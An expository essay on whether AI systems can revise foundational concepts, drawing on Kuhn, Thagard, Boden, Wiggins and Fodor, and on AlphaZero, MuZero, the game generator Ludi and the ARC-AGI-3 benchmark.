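# Whether AI Systems Can Revise the Foundational Concepts They Use to Describe the World

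## What it means to revise a foundational concept

A foundational concept is one that a field uses to state its other concepts, its laws and its questions. Absolute time was a foundational concept in Newtonian physics. Physicists assumed that a single time applies to everyone, however fast they travel, and they described speed, force and the paths of the planets in terms of it. Conceptual revision means replacing or restructuring such a concept, rather than adding a belief or another concept stated in the old terms. Scientists have done this, but whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can is an open question, and their skill at solving hard problems does not settle it.

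Compare a better chess move with a new idea of time. A chess program can find a move that no grandmaster has considered, but it cannot change how the pieces move. The computational biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), sets science against chess on exactly this point: a more powerful scientific intelligence could change the core concepts that people use to describe the world. (This is a forecast. Carter names no system that has done it.)

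If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100, adding the two speeds (w = u + v) gives her speed over the ground as 105. Olivieri and Hernández (2026) point out in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* that this rule assumes absolute time. The sum is correct only if an hour is the same for the passenger as for someone on the platform. Albert Einstein abandoned that assumption in 1905, a step that more careful measurement of u and v would not have led him to take.

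### Four terms

A concept lets people sort things, as the concept *planet* lets them divide the lights in the night sky into planets and everything else. Many concepts have definitions in terms of other concepts. Speed, for example, is distance divided by time. A primitive, such as time in Newton's mechanics, is a basic term for which the language has no such definition.

A system's hypothesis space is the set of all descriptions it can represent. A program that fits lines of the form y = ax + b has only straight lines in its hypothesis space, so it will never return a parabola, however much data and computing time it gets.

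Description length scores a theory by the number of symbols or bits needed to state it, plus the number needed to state the data given the theory: L(T) + L(D|T). For example, a string of 1,000 binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 except in three places takes 1,000 bits to write out. The theory "repeat 01" takes a few dozen bits, and each exception adds about ten, enough to pick out one position in a thousand. The first term penalises a theory that merely lists the data, and the second penalises a theory that is short but wrong. The count depends on the language, because one language may have a word for something that another has to spell out. This is a problem when the language itself is being revised.

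### Four degrees of change

People who ask whether a machine can change a theory may have any of these in mind:

- *Changing a value*: the vocabulary and the laws stay as they were, and a number in them moves.
- *Adding a law*: someone states a new regularity in the vocabulary that the field already has.
- *Adding a derived concept*: someone introduces a new term and defines it by old ones.
- *Conceptual revision*: someone replaces or restructures a primitive, and the concepts that rest on it shift too.

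The history of the word "planet" has examples of all four. The ancient Greeks counted the Moon and the Sun as planets, along with Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, according to NASA's *What is a planet?*. In their system, all seven went around the Earth. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy also put the Earth at the centre, and in the sixteenth century Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun there instead. According to K. Brad Wray's *Thomas Kuhn: The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a guide to the 1962 book by the historian and philosopher of science, Ptolemy used "planet" to mean a wandering star, one that does not move with the fixed stars, while Copernicus used it to mean a body that circles the Sun.

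An astronomer who corrects the figure for how long Mars takes to complete its circuit changes a value. This can be difficult. Wray explains that after Johannes Kepler worked out a model for Mars, astronomers applied it to the other planets and to moons and comets, which took some ingenuity because they had to modify its parameters for each body.

Kepler's model also contains a new law: the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas of the planet's ellipse in equal times. The words "area", "time", "planet" and "Sun" were all already in use. But Peter Barker, who studies the episode as a case of conceptual change, locates the break with ancient astronomy more in Kepler's concept of an orbit than in Copernicus's system, though he grants that other historians might place the emphasis elsewhere. If Barker is right, the old vocabulary lacked a term Kepler needed, and his law included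 a conceptual revision. Whether a statement counts as a new law or as a conceptual revision therefore depends on which concepts one thinks the field already had.

Velocity shows the same difficulty more clearly. Einstein replaced the sum of two speeds, u + v, with w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. Two speeds of 0.5c combine to 0.8c instead of c, while the correction for the passenger on the train is less than one part in a thousand trillion. A Newtonian would have recognized every symbol in the formula. A curve-fitting program could produce it from a table of measurements without changing the concept of absolute time, so the right formula is weak evidence of conceptual revision. Olivieri and Hernández make the related point that the change from the old rule to the new one alters the constraints and transformations around the equation as well as the equation itself.

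"Moon", in the general sense of a body that circles a planet, is an example of a derived concept. Anyone who has the concepts "planet" and "circles" can replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs, so the word makes statements shorter but doesn't make new ones possible. The shorter length may still help a great deal when a system can only consider hypotheses up to a certain size.

To count the Earth as a planet, Copernicus had to change the concepts of "earth" and "motion" as well as "planet." Ptolemy's followers had all the words for his definition of a planet, "a body that circles the Sun," but they measured motion against the Earth. In a passage that Kliman (1998) quoted on an economics mailing list, Kuhn wrote of the people who called Copernicus mad: "Part of what they meant by 'earth' was fixed position." Changing these concepts also changed some of astronomy's questions.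 For example, astronomers had treated the occasional backward movement of Mars across the sky as a question about Mars, but it became largely a question about the moving observer.

Scholars disagree about whether the Moon changed class. In a 1979 essay excerpted in the blog post *Thomas Kuhn* (2011), Kuhn wrote that the Earth became a planet and the Moon ceased to be one. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, reviewed astronomical publications in five languages and concluded that the Earth became a planet and the Sun became a fixed star, but the Moon remained a planet and other moons joined it. Galileo announced the moons of Jupiter in 1610 as four new planets. Christiaan Huygens and Giovanni Cassini also classified the moons of Saturn as planets, and astronomers continued to teach that moons are planets until the 1920s.

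Metzger and colleagues have a stake in this, since they oppose the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun. Still, the word "planet" appears in the old texts regardless of that vote. The safest reading is that the Sun and the Earth changed class in the Copernican revolution and that the Moon stopped being classed as a planet centuries later.

### Kuhn's revolutions and Thagard's ladder

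Kuhn gave a general account of when such changes happen. He held that researchers in a mature field do normal science most of the time, solving puzzles with a shared paradigm, meaning a set of theories, instruments, values and model solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* likens this to working on a crossword or a chess problem, where the solver expects a solution and knows the methods. Scientists set aside or explain away results that do not fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. If especially troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows when the community adopts a rival paradigm, which has to keep most of the old one's problem-solving power but may lose some of its explanations.

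Changing values and adding laws or derived concepts are mostly part of normal science, while conceptual revision happens in revolutions. Kuhn called the paradigms before and after a revolution incommensurable because no common language can express both without loss. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Kuhn always meant this to apply only to particular terms. Revolutions are also carried out by communities, so a machine working alone could produce a revised concept but not a revolution.

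The philosopher Paul Thagard, in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), drew finer distinctions, ranking changes to a body of knowledge from mildest to most radical. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) describes his scheme. Thagard treated a body of knowledge as a network containing kind-links (a canary is a kind of bird), part-links (a beak is part of a bird), rules (canaries are yellow) and instances (Tweety is a canary). The mildest changes add an instance or a rule. More radical changes add part-links, then kind-links, then concepts. The next step is to collapse an old distinction, as Charles Darwin did with species and varieties. In "branch jumping", a concept moves to another part of the hierarchy, as humans did when Darwin classed them as animals. The most radical change, "tree switching", replaces the principle that orders the whole hierarchy, as Darwin did by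 classifying living things by descent instead of by form.

These examples are biological, but the labels also fit astronomy reasonably well. The Earth jumped branches when astronomers reclassified it as a planet, and so did the Sun when they reclassified it as a star. Astronomers seem to have switched trees when they began sorting bodies by what they circle instead of by how they appear to wander. Thagard's categories match the four degrees less closely, because his network does not represent changes of value and his new concepts need not have definitions in old terms. His three most radical kinds of change, however, all count as conceptual revision.

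Thagard also challenged formal theories of belief revision, which describe how to add or drop a belief while keeping a set of beliefs consistent. He claimed that such theories could capture only the mildest changes on his list, because the others rearrange the whole network. Bozdag and De Benedetto answered with a formal system that revises the network directly. Suppose the network places orcas under fish, and a new link places them under mammals. The system adds the new link to the old network and fills in any links that follow. This puts orcas in two branches, which the system's rules forbid, so it keeps a consistent part of the result, giving priority to the new link.

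Bozdag and De Benedetto reproduce eight of the nine degrees of conceptual change that Thagard distinguished. They leave out tree switching because it alters how one interprets the network from outside, not the links within it. Their formal model therefore doesn't capture the most radical change that Copernicus made. It also takes the new classification as an input, so a mechanical procedure can repair the rest of the network only after someone has had the idea that orcas are mammals.

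### Three questions in one

"Can AI do it?" therefore runs together three questions, and a system might pass on one and fail on the next.

To revise a concept, a system must be able to represent the new one. The line-fitting program cannot represent a parabola, so it cannot make that revision. But representing a new concept is not enough. Aristarchus of Samos presented a model with the Sun at the centre in the third century BCE, as NASA notes, but it did not win general acceptance, and some eighteen centuries passed before Copernicus revived it.

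It is hard to tell whether a system reached a new concept unaided. This is already a problem with Copernicus, whose idea was ancient, and it is harder with a language model, whose training text may contain the very revision a tester hopes to see it make. The design of a test can also give the system help. Olivieri and Hernández built a benchmark of "transition cards", each of which gives a source theory, observations from several regimes (for instance, low speeds, high speeds and the overlap between them) and a finite list of candidate changes. Their method scores each candidate by how badly it fails to fit the data, to agree with itself where regimes overlap, and to recover the old theory where the old theory worked. The intended candidate usually scores best. This is a useful result about choosing among concepts, but the people who wrote the list had already come up with the candidates,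 and Olivieri and Hernández disclaim any attempt at open-ended theory invention. They also count a new constraint or a new form of law as an extension of the language, which is a lower standard than conceptual revision.

A system might adopt a new concept for good reasons, but it might also do so by luck or because its training rewarded novelty. Galileo's argument that the Earth moves, which Metzger and colleagues reconstruct, is an example of better reasons. He argued that the Moon is opaque and shines by reflected light, and he inferred the same about Venus from its phases. Sunlight reflected from the Earth onto the Moon showed that the Earth, too, would look like a brilliant star from far away. He concluded that planets are dark bodies that reflect light, while fixed stars emit their own. The Earth therefore belongs with the planets and should share their motion. This argument required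 the Moon to be a planet, since it was the one Galileo could observe best.

Reasons of this kind did not quickly settle the choice between Ptolemy's theory and the Copernican theory, which by Wray's reckoning replaced it about 70 years after Copernicus published. Kuhn thought that no rule could compel such a choice. Scientists share standards such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but they can disagree about what satisfies each standard and how much weight it deserves. A machine that replaced this judgement with a comparison of description lengths would still need a language in which to count the symbols, and the two sides in a conceptual revision disagree about which terms that language should have.

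## What a game-playing program can change and what it cannot

A few symbols are enough to define chess. The game has a set of states S, a starting state s₀, a list A(s) of the legal moves in each state s, and a transition function T(s, a), which gives the new state after a player makes move a in state s. Every finished game has a score z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A state includes more than where the pieces stand. If White's king moves and later returns to its square, the board can look the same as before, but White has lost the right to castle (to move the king and a rook in one turn). The state must also include how often a position has occurred and how long the players have gone without a capture or a pawn move, because either can lead to a draw.

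A chess program takes a state s and returns a move from A(s), the set of legal moves. A stronger program chooses better moves, but it can't change A or the transition function T, because no legal move changes how knights move. An agent that wins by editing the file in which the computer stores the position breaks a rule without revising any concept.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the complete rules of chess but no human games or advice on strategy (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The program uses the rules to work out which positions follow from a sequence of moves, to recognize the end of a game and to score it.

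The part that AlphaZero learns is a neural network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). For each state, p gives a probability to every move and v estimates the final score. Before each move the program also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations, 800 of them per move during training. The search favours moves with a high probability and a high value that it has not yet tried often. The share of visits that each move receives forms a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it comes from looking ahead. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

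l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network's predicted result is far from the actual one, and −πᵀ log p is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The remaining term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match and lost no games.

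Silver and colleagues also fixed the list of moves that the network can output. They allotted 73 moves to each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 in all. Of the 73, 56 run in straight or diagonal lines like a queen's, eight are knight's moves, and nine turn a pawn into a piece other than a queen. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. The list doesn't include a leap of three squares forward and one to the side, so if that move were added to chess, AlphaZero could not play it until someone rebuilt its output. The line-fitting program has the same kind of limit, because it can never return a parabola.

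The training method is more general than the networks it produces. Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that needs less from its designers. MuZero replaces the rules inside AlphaZero's search with a learned model made up of three functions. The function h turns the boards seen so far into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns a reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The function f computes p and v from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does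 from the board. The search can therefore look many moves ahead without using A or T. Training compares the model's predictions, up to five moves ahead, with what happened in the games.

| Part of the game | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Board positions as input | supplied | supplied |
| Legal moves in the actual position | supplied | supplied |
| Legal moves later in the search | supplied | learned |
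| Effect of a move in the search | supplied | learned |
| End of the game in the search | supplied | learned |
| Score of a finished game | supplied | supplied, as a reward |
| Move probabilities and values | learned | learned |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times longer than in training, its learned model still did as well as a perfect one. But some knowledge of the rules entered through the design. AlphaZero's input covers the last eight board positions, whereas for chess the researchers gave MuZero the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. That number fits the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without progress.

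MuZero's hidden states do not have to match the true state of the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues remark that the program is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make for the best planning, so it might represent chess in terms that no player would recognize. This still falls short of conceptual revision, because MuZero had no earlier description of chess to give up. It is also learning rules that other people have fixed, so if its model wrongly predicts what a bishop can do, training on the games it plays will correct the error.

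### Rules are not concepts

Carter is right that a chess engine cannot change how the pieces move. But he contrasts a rule of chess with a concept of science. Scientists cannot change the rules of nature either; Copernicus, for example, did not alter the path of Mars. A fairer comparison is whether a chess program can change the concepts players use to describe a position, such as king safety.

Carter's contrast still holds in a different form. The rules of chess are a complete and correct description of the game because people created the game by writing them down. No discovery about chess could show that "square" or "legal move" was the wrong concept for describing it. Absolute time was a guess about the world, so it could turn out to be wrong even after two centuries of success. An engine playing by the official rules cannot discover that their concepts are wrong in this way, however well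 it plays.

It can nevertheless acquire concepts that nobody gave it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players use (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from Stockfish's code for evaluating positions, including material (the combined worth of the pieces), mobility, threats and king safety, and wrote 116 more themselves.

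The researchers saved copies of the network during a million training steps. For each concept, copy and layer, they used up to 100,000 positions from human games to fit a probe, a weighted sum of the layer's outputs that approximates the concept's value as closely as possible. They kept the probe simple, with most of its weights at zero, because a more powerful one might learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. They then measured its accuracy on new positions by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. They also ran the probe on the raw board. If it does better on a layer of the network than on the board, the network has partly computed the concept.

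Many concepts appeared within a short stretch of training. The probe could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation during the first 16,000 steps, but by step 64,000 it reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted the network's own estimate of who would win. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The weights for the pieces settled near the values that beginners learn from books.

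Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between saved versions of AlphaZero and described how the versions differed. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, and that the step 64,000 version beat the step 32,000 version mainly because it understood king safety better. His account matches the order found with the probes.

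AlphaZero's opening preferences developed differently from those of human players. People in the earliest recorded games nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they broadened their choice over five centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. Its training runs also differed from one another, which suggests that chess allows more than one route to strong play. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply for Black, and the other two gave over 85% to a different reply.

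McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes show correlation, not causation. A probe can succeed because the network computes something correlated with the concept, or because it computes the concept but doesn't use it. Probes can also find only the concepts people thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a different method, which extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, and reports that four grandmasters then studied them.

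The concepts in the probing experiment are all derived concepts by definition, because each is a function of the position and so can be worked out from it. A program that first counts pieces and later weighs the safety of the king has arguably changed its idea of a good position, much as astronomers changed their idea of a planet. But A, T and z are the same for the early network and the late one, so a match between them decides which evaluation is better, even if nobody understands either. Ptolemy's followers and the Copernicans had no comparable test, partly because they disagreed about what counted as moving.

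### Programs and people that change the rules

Kramnik and researchers at DeepMind chose nine changes to the rules of chess and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each (Tomašev, Paquet et al., 2020, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*). One version has no castling, and another lets players capture their own pieces. In a third, a player wins instead of drawing if the opponent is stalemated, meaning not in check but without a legal move.

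AlphaZero often used the new moves. When pawns could move sideways, they did so in 99.6% of games, and these moves made up 11.4% of all moves. It captured its own pieces in about half of the games where this was legal, usually giving up a pawn. The value of pieces and openings changed from one version of chess to another. The Chigorin Defence, a slightly inferior opening for Black in ordinary chess, looked close to a forced loss when pawns could move sideways.

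Changing one rule can also undermine rules that people leave alone. In ordinary chess, a pawn move restarts the count towards the 50-move draw because pawns can't move backwards, so each pawn move is progress. Once pawns can retreat, two players could shuffle them back and forth forever. Tomašev and colleagues noticed that pawn moves no longer guaranteed progress and stopped letting them restart the count. AlphaZero then learned to play the repaired game. People made every change to A, T and z, while the program relearned p and v.

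A program can also change the rules. Cameron Browne's Ludi, the subject of his 2008 doctoral thesis, generated new board games. Browne wrote a game-description language in which a game's rules form a tree, with branches for the board, the legal moves and the conditions for winning. Ludi took existing games in this language, swapped or altered branches to create new games, played these against itself and scored them on measures such as how often the lead changed hands.

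Ludi's best-known game is Yavalath, which people play and a publisher has sold. Players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses unless the same stone also completes a four. This leads to tactics that are not obvious from the rules. For example, White can force a win by threatening to make four where the blocking stone would give Black three in a row.

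Ludi therefore does what Carter points out a chess engine cannot do, but it still revises no foundational concept. Browne's language could already express both winning by making a row and losing by making one, and Yavalath combines them in a way people had overlooked. Ludi could search widely among the games the language can describe, but it could not add a term for something the language left out, such as cards that a player hides from the opponent, so Browne would have had to add it.

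Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has used games in talks to rank three kinds of creativity. The lowest is interpolation, in which a program blends examples it has seen, such as when it produces a typical picture of a cat after seeing many. The next is extrapolation, in which a program goes beyond its examples. His usual example is a move that AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which professionals would not have considered. The highest is invention, and Hassabis asks whether a program could invent a game as good as Go, given only a description of the qualities it should have.

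Yavalath is a modest step in that direction, though few would rank it with Go. But a program could meet Hassabis's challenge without revising a concept. The rules of Go are short, and a language with terms for stones, neighbouring points and capture can express them. For a program that has such a language, the hard part is recognizing which of countless short sets of rules would occupy people for centuries, and that takes excellent judgement about games. Inventing the concept of capture in a language that had no term for it would be closer to what Copernicus did.

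### Working out hidden rules

Scientists often have to work without being told the rules, a situation the examples so far leave out. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this directly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of keys, and can sometimes click on a cell. The player has to find out by trial and error what the keys do and how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

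Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. If a strong human player finishes a level in h actions and an AI system takes a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

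Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, at the release in March 2026. The foundation ran the models with a short common prompt and no harness, meaning no added software to manage a model's memory or its access to tools. In one game, a harness built at Duke University raised the same model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% by letting it run code to search its record of earlier moves. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

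A high score without such help would be strong evidence that an AI system can infer unfamiliar rules and goals, but weak evidence that it can revise its concepts. The evidence would be weak because the foundation designed the games using only what psychologists call core knowledge: lasting objects, simple geometry, everyday physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. A player might discover that a red block slides until it hits a wall and that covering three marks ends the level. This is a new law about blocks, walls and marks, but the player had those concepts from the start. A player who guesses wrongly and tries again is also changing a belief rather than a concept.

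The foundation's test of novelty does not require new concepts either. Its designers judged two games too alike if one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a sensible use of description length, and it keeps developers from preparing a system for every game in advance. But two games can need very different programs even though both are about objects that move and collide. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which set out the plans for the benchmark, lists exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as the abilities the benchmark would demand, but does not list replacing a basic concept.

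The low scores of March are therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems can revise concepts, and high scores would be little better. A better test would include games in which one of the core ideas fails. For example, coloured shapes might behave like lasting objects for several levels, followed by a level that makes sense only to a player who ignores the shapes and tracks the number of cells of each colour in every row. Such a player would have given up "object" as the basic unit of the game. A sceptic could still reply that the player already had the ideas of cells, rows and numbers, and had merely searched further among them.

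## Whether changing the space of ideas differs from searching a larger one

A sceptic can make the same reply about any program. The program's code must have allowed it to reach any new idea it reaches, so the sceptic can describe the change as a longer search through possibilities that were there from the start. If every change is such a search, it is hard to see what it would mean for a machine to replace a concept.

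The usual names for the two sides of this dispute, exploratory and transformational creativity, come from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes a conceptual space as a style of thinking that a culture accepts, such as a theory of molecules, a school of painting or a national cuisine. Rules, mostly unstated, define the space much as grammar defines the sentences of English. Exploratory creativity means producing new items by following the rules, as a chess engine does when it finds a new move. Transformational creativity means altering or dropping a rule so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

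Boden's example of transformational creativity is benzene. Chemists who assume that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms can't propose a ring, however many strings they try. Friedrich von Kekulé changed that assumption when he suggested that benzene is a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry. But he needed no new vocabulary, since a ring is a string whose ends meet. Transformational creativity therefore covers more than conceptual revision.

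Boden admits there is no clear line between exploring a space of ideas and transforming it. Even a trivial change to a rule allows something that was impossible before, and even amateur painters slightly change the style they learned. She would count such tweaks as exploration, so someone must judge in each case whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

### Searching among the rules

Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist, tried to make the distinction precise in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). He starts with a universe, U, that contains every possible concept, and adds three sets of rules:

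- R decides which members of U belong to the conceptual space, C. For chemists before Kekulé, R admitted only open chains.
- T is a creator's technique for getting from one idea to the next.
- E decides how good an idea is.

Wiggins separates R from T because a community usually shares R, while T belongs to an individual. An expert organist and a beginner may both try to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. The rules of the style are the same for both, but the organist's technique leads to good harmonies and the beginner's does not. An idea can therefore lie inside the space and still be out of someone's reach. Wiggins uses these sets to diagnose what has gone wrong when a creator gets stuck or breaks the rules:

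| Situation | Wiggins's term | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| U contains nothing of value | hopeless uninspiration | the designer has to step in |
| C contains nothing of value | conceptual uninspiration | usually R |
| T reaches nothing of value in C | generative uninspiration | usually T |
| T yields some valuable items outside C | productive aberration | R and T |

Wiggins argues that transforming a space is the same activity as exploring one, carried out at a higher level. The rules in R and T are strings of symbols in a language, L, so a program can treat L as a new universe and search it for better rules, using further rules to guide the search. A change in the rules is worth making if it allows an idea that is valuable under E. Boden replies that the two still differ because transformation, unlike exploration, changes some of the space's initial rules, even if the rules for changing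 rules stay fixed.

Wiggins and Boden disagree less than it seems, because Wiggins describes the whole system, including whatever changes the rules, while Boden describes the space that the rules define. But Wiggins gives a good reason not to always rank transformation above exploration. Changing R, the rules that define the space, might add only a single dull item, while a search under the old rules might find something everyone had missed for centuries.

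Wiggins's treatment of E, the standard for judging ideas, fits Kekulé better than it fits Copernicus. Chemists could judge Kekulé's ring by their existing standard, whether it explained the chemical data. Ptolemy's followers and the Copernicans weighed their standards differently. Wiggins leaves the question of how new ideas change E to later work.

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, ask which changes transform a space most. They represent the space as a graph in which each node is a rule or assumption and each arrow runs from a node to something it depends on. The arrows never form a loop, and nodes that depend on nothing else are axioms. In their graph of ancient astronomy, the predictions for the planets depend on Ptolemy's model of circles moving on circles, which depends on the axioms that the Earth stands still at the centre and that heavenly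 motion is circular and uniform.

Schapiro and colleagues measure a node's transformative potential by counting the nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Ptolemy's model scores 1 and each axiom scores 2. They prove that in any such graph with at least one non-axiom, the highest score belongs to an axiom. The non-axiom with the most dependents, v, depends on some other node, u. Everything that depends on v also depends on u, and so does v itself, so u has at least one more dependent than v. Since no other non-axiom has more dependents than v, u must be an axiom.

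This explains why replacing absolute time disrupted so much of Newtonian physics. Among other changes, physicists had to replace the formula for momentum, p = mv, with p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²). But the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of an axiom, and it doesn't help in choosing which axiom to change or what to replace it with. The scores also depend on how finely someone divides a theory into nodes.

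Every node in the graph, including any that replaces another, stands for a set of strings in one fixed language. Wiggins's universe likewise contains all possible concepts from the beginning. In both formal accounts, transformation happens inside a larger space that never changes, which is what the sceptic claims about programs.

### The regress argument

The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

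1. Every change that a program makes to itself follows from its code and its input.
2. The code therefore fixes, for all possible inputs, everything that the program can reach.
3. So any "new" space that the program enters was part of a larger space that was fixed from the start.
4. So the program only ever explores.

The argument leads to a regress. A programmer can write code that changes the program's rules, and more code that changes that code, but the argument's premises still apply to the enlarged program.

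Boden accepts that a program can do only what its code enables it to do, but she points out that the code may include rules for changing itself. A genetic algorithm, for example, makes random changes to a program's rules, and either a scoring function or a person selects the best versions as parents of the next generation. William Latham, a sculptor, let such a program change little more than the numbers in its picture-making rules, and the pictures kept his style. Karl Sims let his program nest one whole picture-making procedure inside another, and it produced pictures that looked nothing like their ancestors. The sceptic will answer that Sims coded the nesting, so everything the program could produce was already in the larger space.

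Suppose the program that can fit only straight lines receives five measurements from a square law: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16). The line with the smallest total of squared errors is y = 4x − 2. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and at x = 10 it predicts 38 when the right answer is 100. Combining laws will not help, because the sum of two straight lines is another straight line. In Wiggins's terms, C contains nothing of value and R has to change.

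Now suppose the program can multiply variables by each other as well as by fixed numbers. It writes y = x·x, which fits the data exactly. It can also write x·x·x and countless other laws that it couldn't state before, so its hypothesis space is larger than it was.

The programmer may have included multiplication in a list of spare operations, with an instruction to try one whenever the errors form a pattern. If so, the sceptic is right, because anyone who read the code could have worked out in advance which formulas the program could consider.

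But the program might have no such list and instead be able to write small procedures out of additions, comparisons and open-ended loops. It could then build multiplication of whole numbers, by adding x to a running total x times, and name the procedure. Some programs extend their own language in roughly this way. The sceptic can still say that the square law was expressible all along, as a loop. But the "larger space" is now everything a computer can calculate. Every general-purpose programming language shares that space, so it no longer helps to distinguish a program that revises its concepts from one that does not.

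In either case, gaining multiplication is not a conceptual revision. The symbols x, y and + mean what they meant before, and every straight-line law is still available, whereas Einstein had to give something up. Conversely, a system can replace its primitives without enlarging its space. A program that locates points by their distances x and y along two axes could switch to the distance r from a centre and an angle θ. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so the program can describe the same curves as before. But the spiral r = θ now has a very short equation, while its equation in x and y is much more complicated. Whether a system's space has grown is therefore a different question from whether it has revised a concept.

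### What a system can reach in practice

The regress argument also applies to people if brains are computable, meaning that a computer could in principle calculate what a brain will do from its state and input. Everything Einstein could ever think would then lie in a larger space fixed by his brain and its possible inputs. Someone who accepts the argument must say either that Einstein only explored that space, or that exploring a large enough space can include replacing a basic concept. Neither option separates people from machines, so a sceptic who wants to separate them has to deny that brains are computable.

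It also matters whether a system can find a theory with the time and memory it has. Suppose the shortest statement of a theory takes 100 bits in the system's present language. There are about 10³⁰ strings of that length, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. If new primitives shorten the statement to 40 bits, the same search takes about 18 minutes. New primitives can therefore make a theory practical to find by blind search even when the old language could already express it.

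To get this saving, the system also has to find the new primitives. If their definitions take 60 bits and no other theory uses them, searching for the primitives and the theory together is no easier than before. The search becomes easier if the system can find the primitives separately, for instance because they also shorten some easier theories that it finds first.

The choice of primitives thus affects which ideas a system will try early and which it will probably never reach. A sceptic might cite a well-known theorem that limits this effect, but the limit can be large. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of an idea's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. In the example, a difference of 60 bits lengthened the search from minutes to trillions of years.

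I think these replies defeat the regress argument as an objection to machines in particular, although they do not refute its third premise. They also imply that exploring a space of ideas and transforming it differ partly in degree. A much faster machine, or one with better search heuristics, might find in the old language what a slower one could find only after changing its primitives.

### Whether anyone can learn a new primitive

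In 1975, the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about people, concluding that nobody can learn a conceptual system more powerful than the one they already have. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces this argument through three versions.

The argument starts from the claim that people learn a concept by forming and testing hypotheses about it. In a typical experiment, people see shapes and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. They can test this hypothesis only if they already have the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*. A concept built from ones they already have adds nothing to what they can express. A new primitive would, but nobody could learn it this way, because stating the hypothesis would require the concept the learner lacks. Similarly, the straight-line program cannot test y = x·x until it has multiplication.

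Statistical learning also searches a fixed set of hypotheses. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates those probabilities as data come in, but updating adds no hypotheses to the set. Training changes a neural network's weights, but the range of possible weights is fixed beforehand. *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, treats this part of the argument as beyond dispute. It notes that even the philosopher W. V. Quine, who relied on association more than most, granted that induction needs a hypothesis space to begin with.

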